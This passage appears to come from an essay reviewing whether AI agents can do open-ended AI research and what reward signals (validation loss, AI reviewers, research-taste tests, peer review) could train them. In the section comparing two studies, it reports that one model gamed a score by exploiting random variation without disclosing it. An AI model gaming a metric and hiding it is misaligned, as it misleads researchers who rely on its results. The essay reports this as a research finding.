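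A lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text.

Epoch's test suggests that an agent can be good at small improvements without being able to find a large one. It can't show that scores miss research value, because it used a score too. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, since it is a published success and most human projects would probably fall short of it.

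In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on expert judgement instead. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, again with fixed weights, the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for GPUs. It reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a paper. The original authors graded the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

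The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

One agent looked for signals inside a model that would reveal when its data had changed. It tried a few without success and concluded that no useful ones existed, which the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". A negative result is useful only if the experiment could have found a positive one. A reward for negative results would therefore have to depend on the strength of the experiment, which a loss doesn't measure.

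Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the faults in these papers were severe enough that the grading method is unlikely to explain both rejections. Newer models may do better.

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their questions with it, the result was again weak, but the agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. In Epoch's test, the model had a score to beat, and it exploited random variation without disclosing this. The contrast fits the idea that a score to beat makes misleading results more likely, but it is only suggestive because the two set-ups differed in many other ways.

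### Rewarding research judgement

A policy could instead learn from a judge that rates research, but the automated judges tested so far are too weak for this. These tests involved no policy training.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the goal and results of a research project and had them choose between the next step its authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders, and a pair counted as a match only if the model picked the authors' step both times. The models matched on 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' step 61.1 percent of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

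The authors' step isn't necessarily the better one, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as a correct answer. Text similarity is a more serious problem for a reward. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' step also had the text more similar to the project description. A rule that always chose the more similar text would match the authors 80 percent of the time, more often than any of the models did. A policy trained to agree with authors could learn that rule without learning to judge research.

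Citation counts are a less objective label than they may look. As Trehan and Chopra point out, they reflect an author's visibility and a venue's prestige more than the quality of the work. They also take years to accumulate.

AI reviewers are another possible source of reward, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. The reviewer built into their system never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults that human graders later found. But both papers were poor, so a program that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. A more lenient outside reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Rewards based on that reviewer's verdicts would have done little to train a policy to improve the papers.

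### How much is objectivity worth?

Supporters of validation loss can rightly reply that none of these alternatives is as objective. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

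Judging ideas without running them is especially unreliable. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either human experts or a language model. Each idea took about 100 hours. Beforehand, reviewers gave the model's ideas a higher average overall score than the human ideas, 5.4 out of 10 compared with 4.6. After seeing the finished projects, reviewers gave the model's ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The model dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. But a reward based on the initial scores would have favoured the model's ideas, whose scores fell more once they were carried out. The study supports running experiments before judging ideas, though people still judged the results.

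Objectivity is only a partial defence of validation loss as a reward. Policy training averages over many samples, which largely cancels random disagreement between reviewers but not a consistent bias, and a loss can be biased too. The five-minute score consistently favours fast early learning, and agreement on the number doesn't remove that bias.

The reward could stay objective and get closer to research value by measuring how much an edit helps later experiments. A researcher could start one search loop from the script with the edit and another without it, run 100 experiments in each, and compare the best scripts on a holdout. In the earlier example, the loop without the edit would probably find the better learning rate anyway, so that edit would receive almost no reward. The new mechanism would keep its advantage unless the loop without it found something as good.

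At five minutes per experiment, this would take about 17 GPU-hours per edit, before any repeats. That is far too slow for a training reward but practical for the 20 or so edits that a long session keeps. It still wouldn't reward a good explanation or a well-chosen question. Expert readers judge those better, even though they often disagree.
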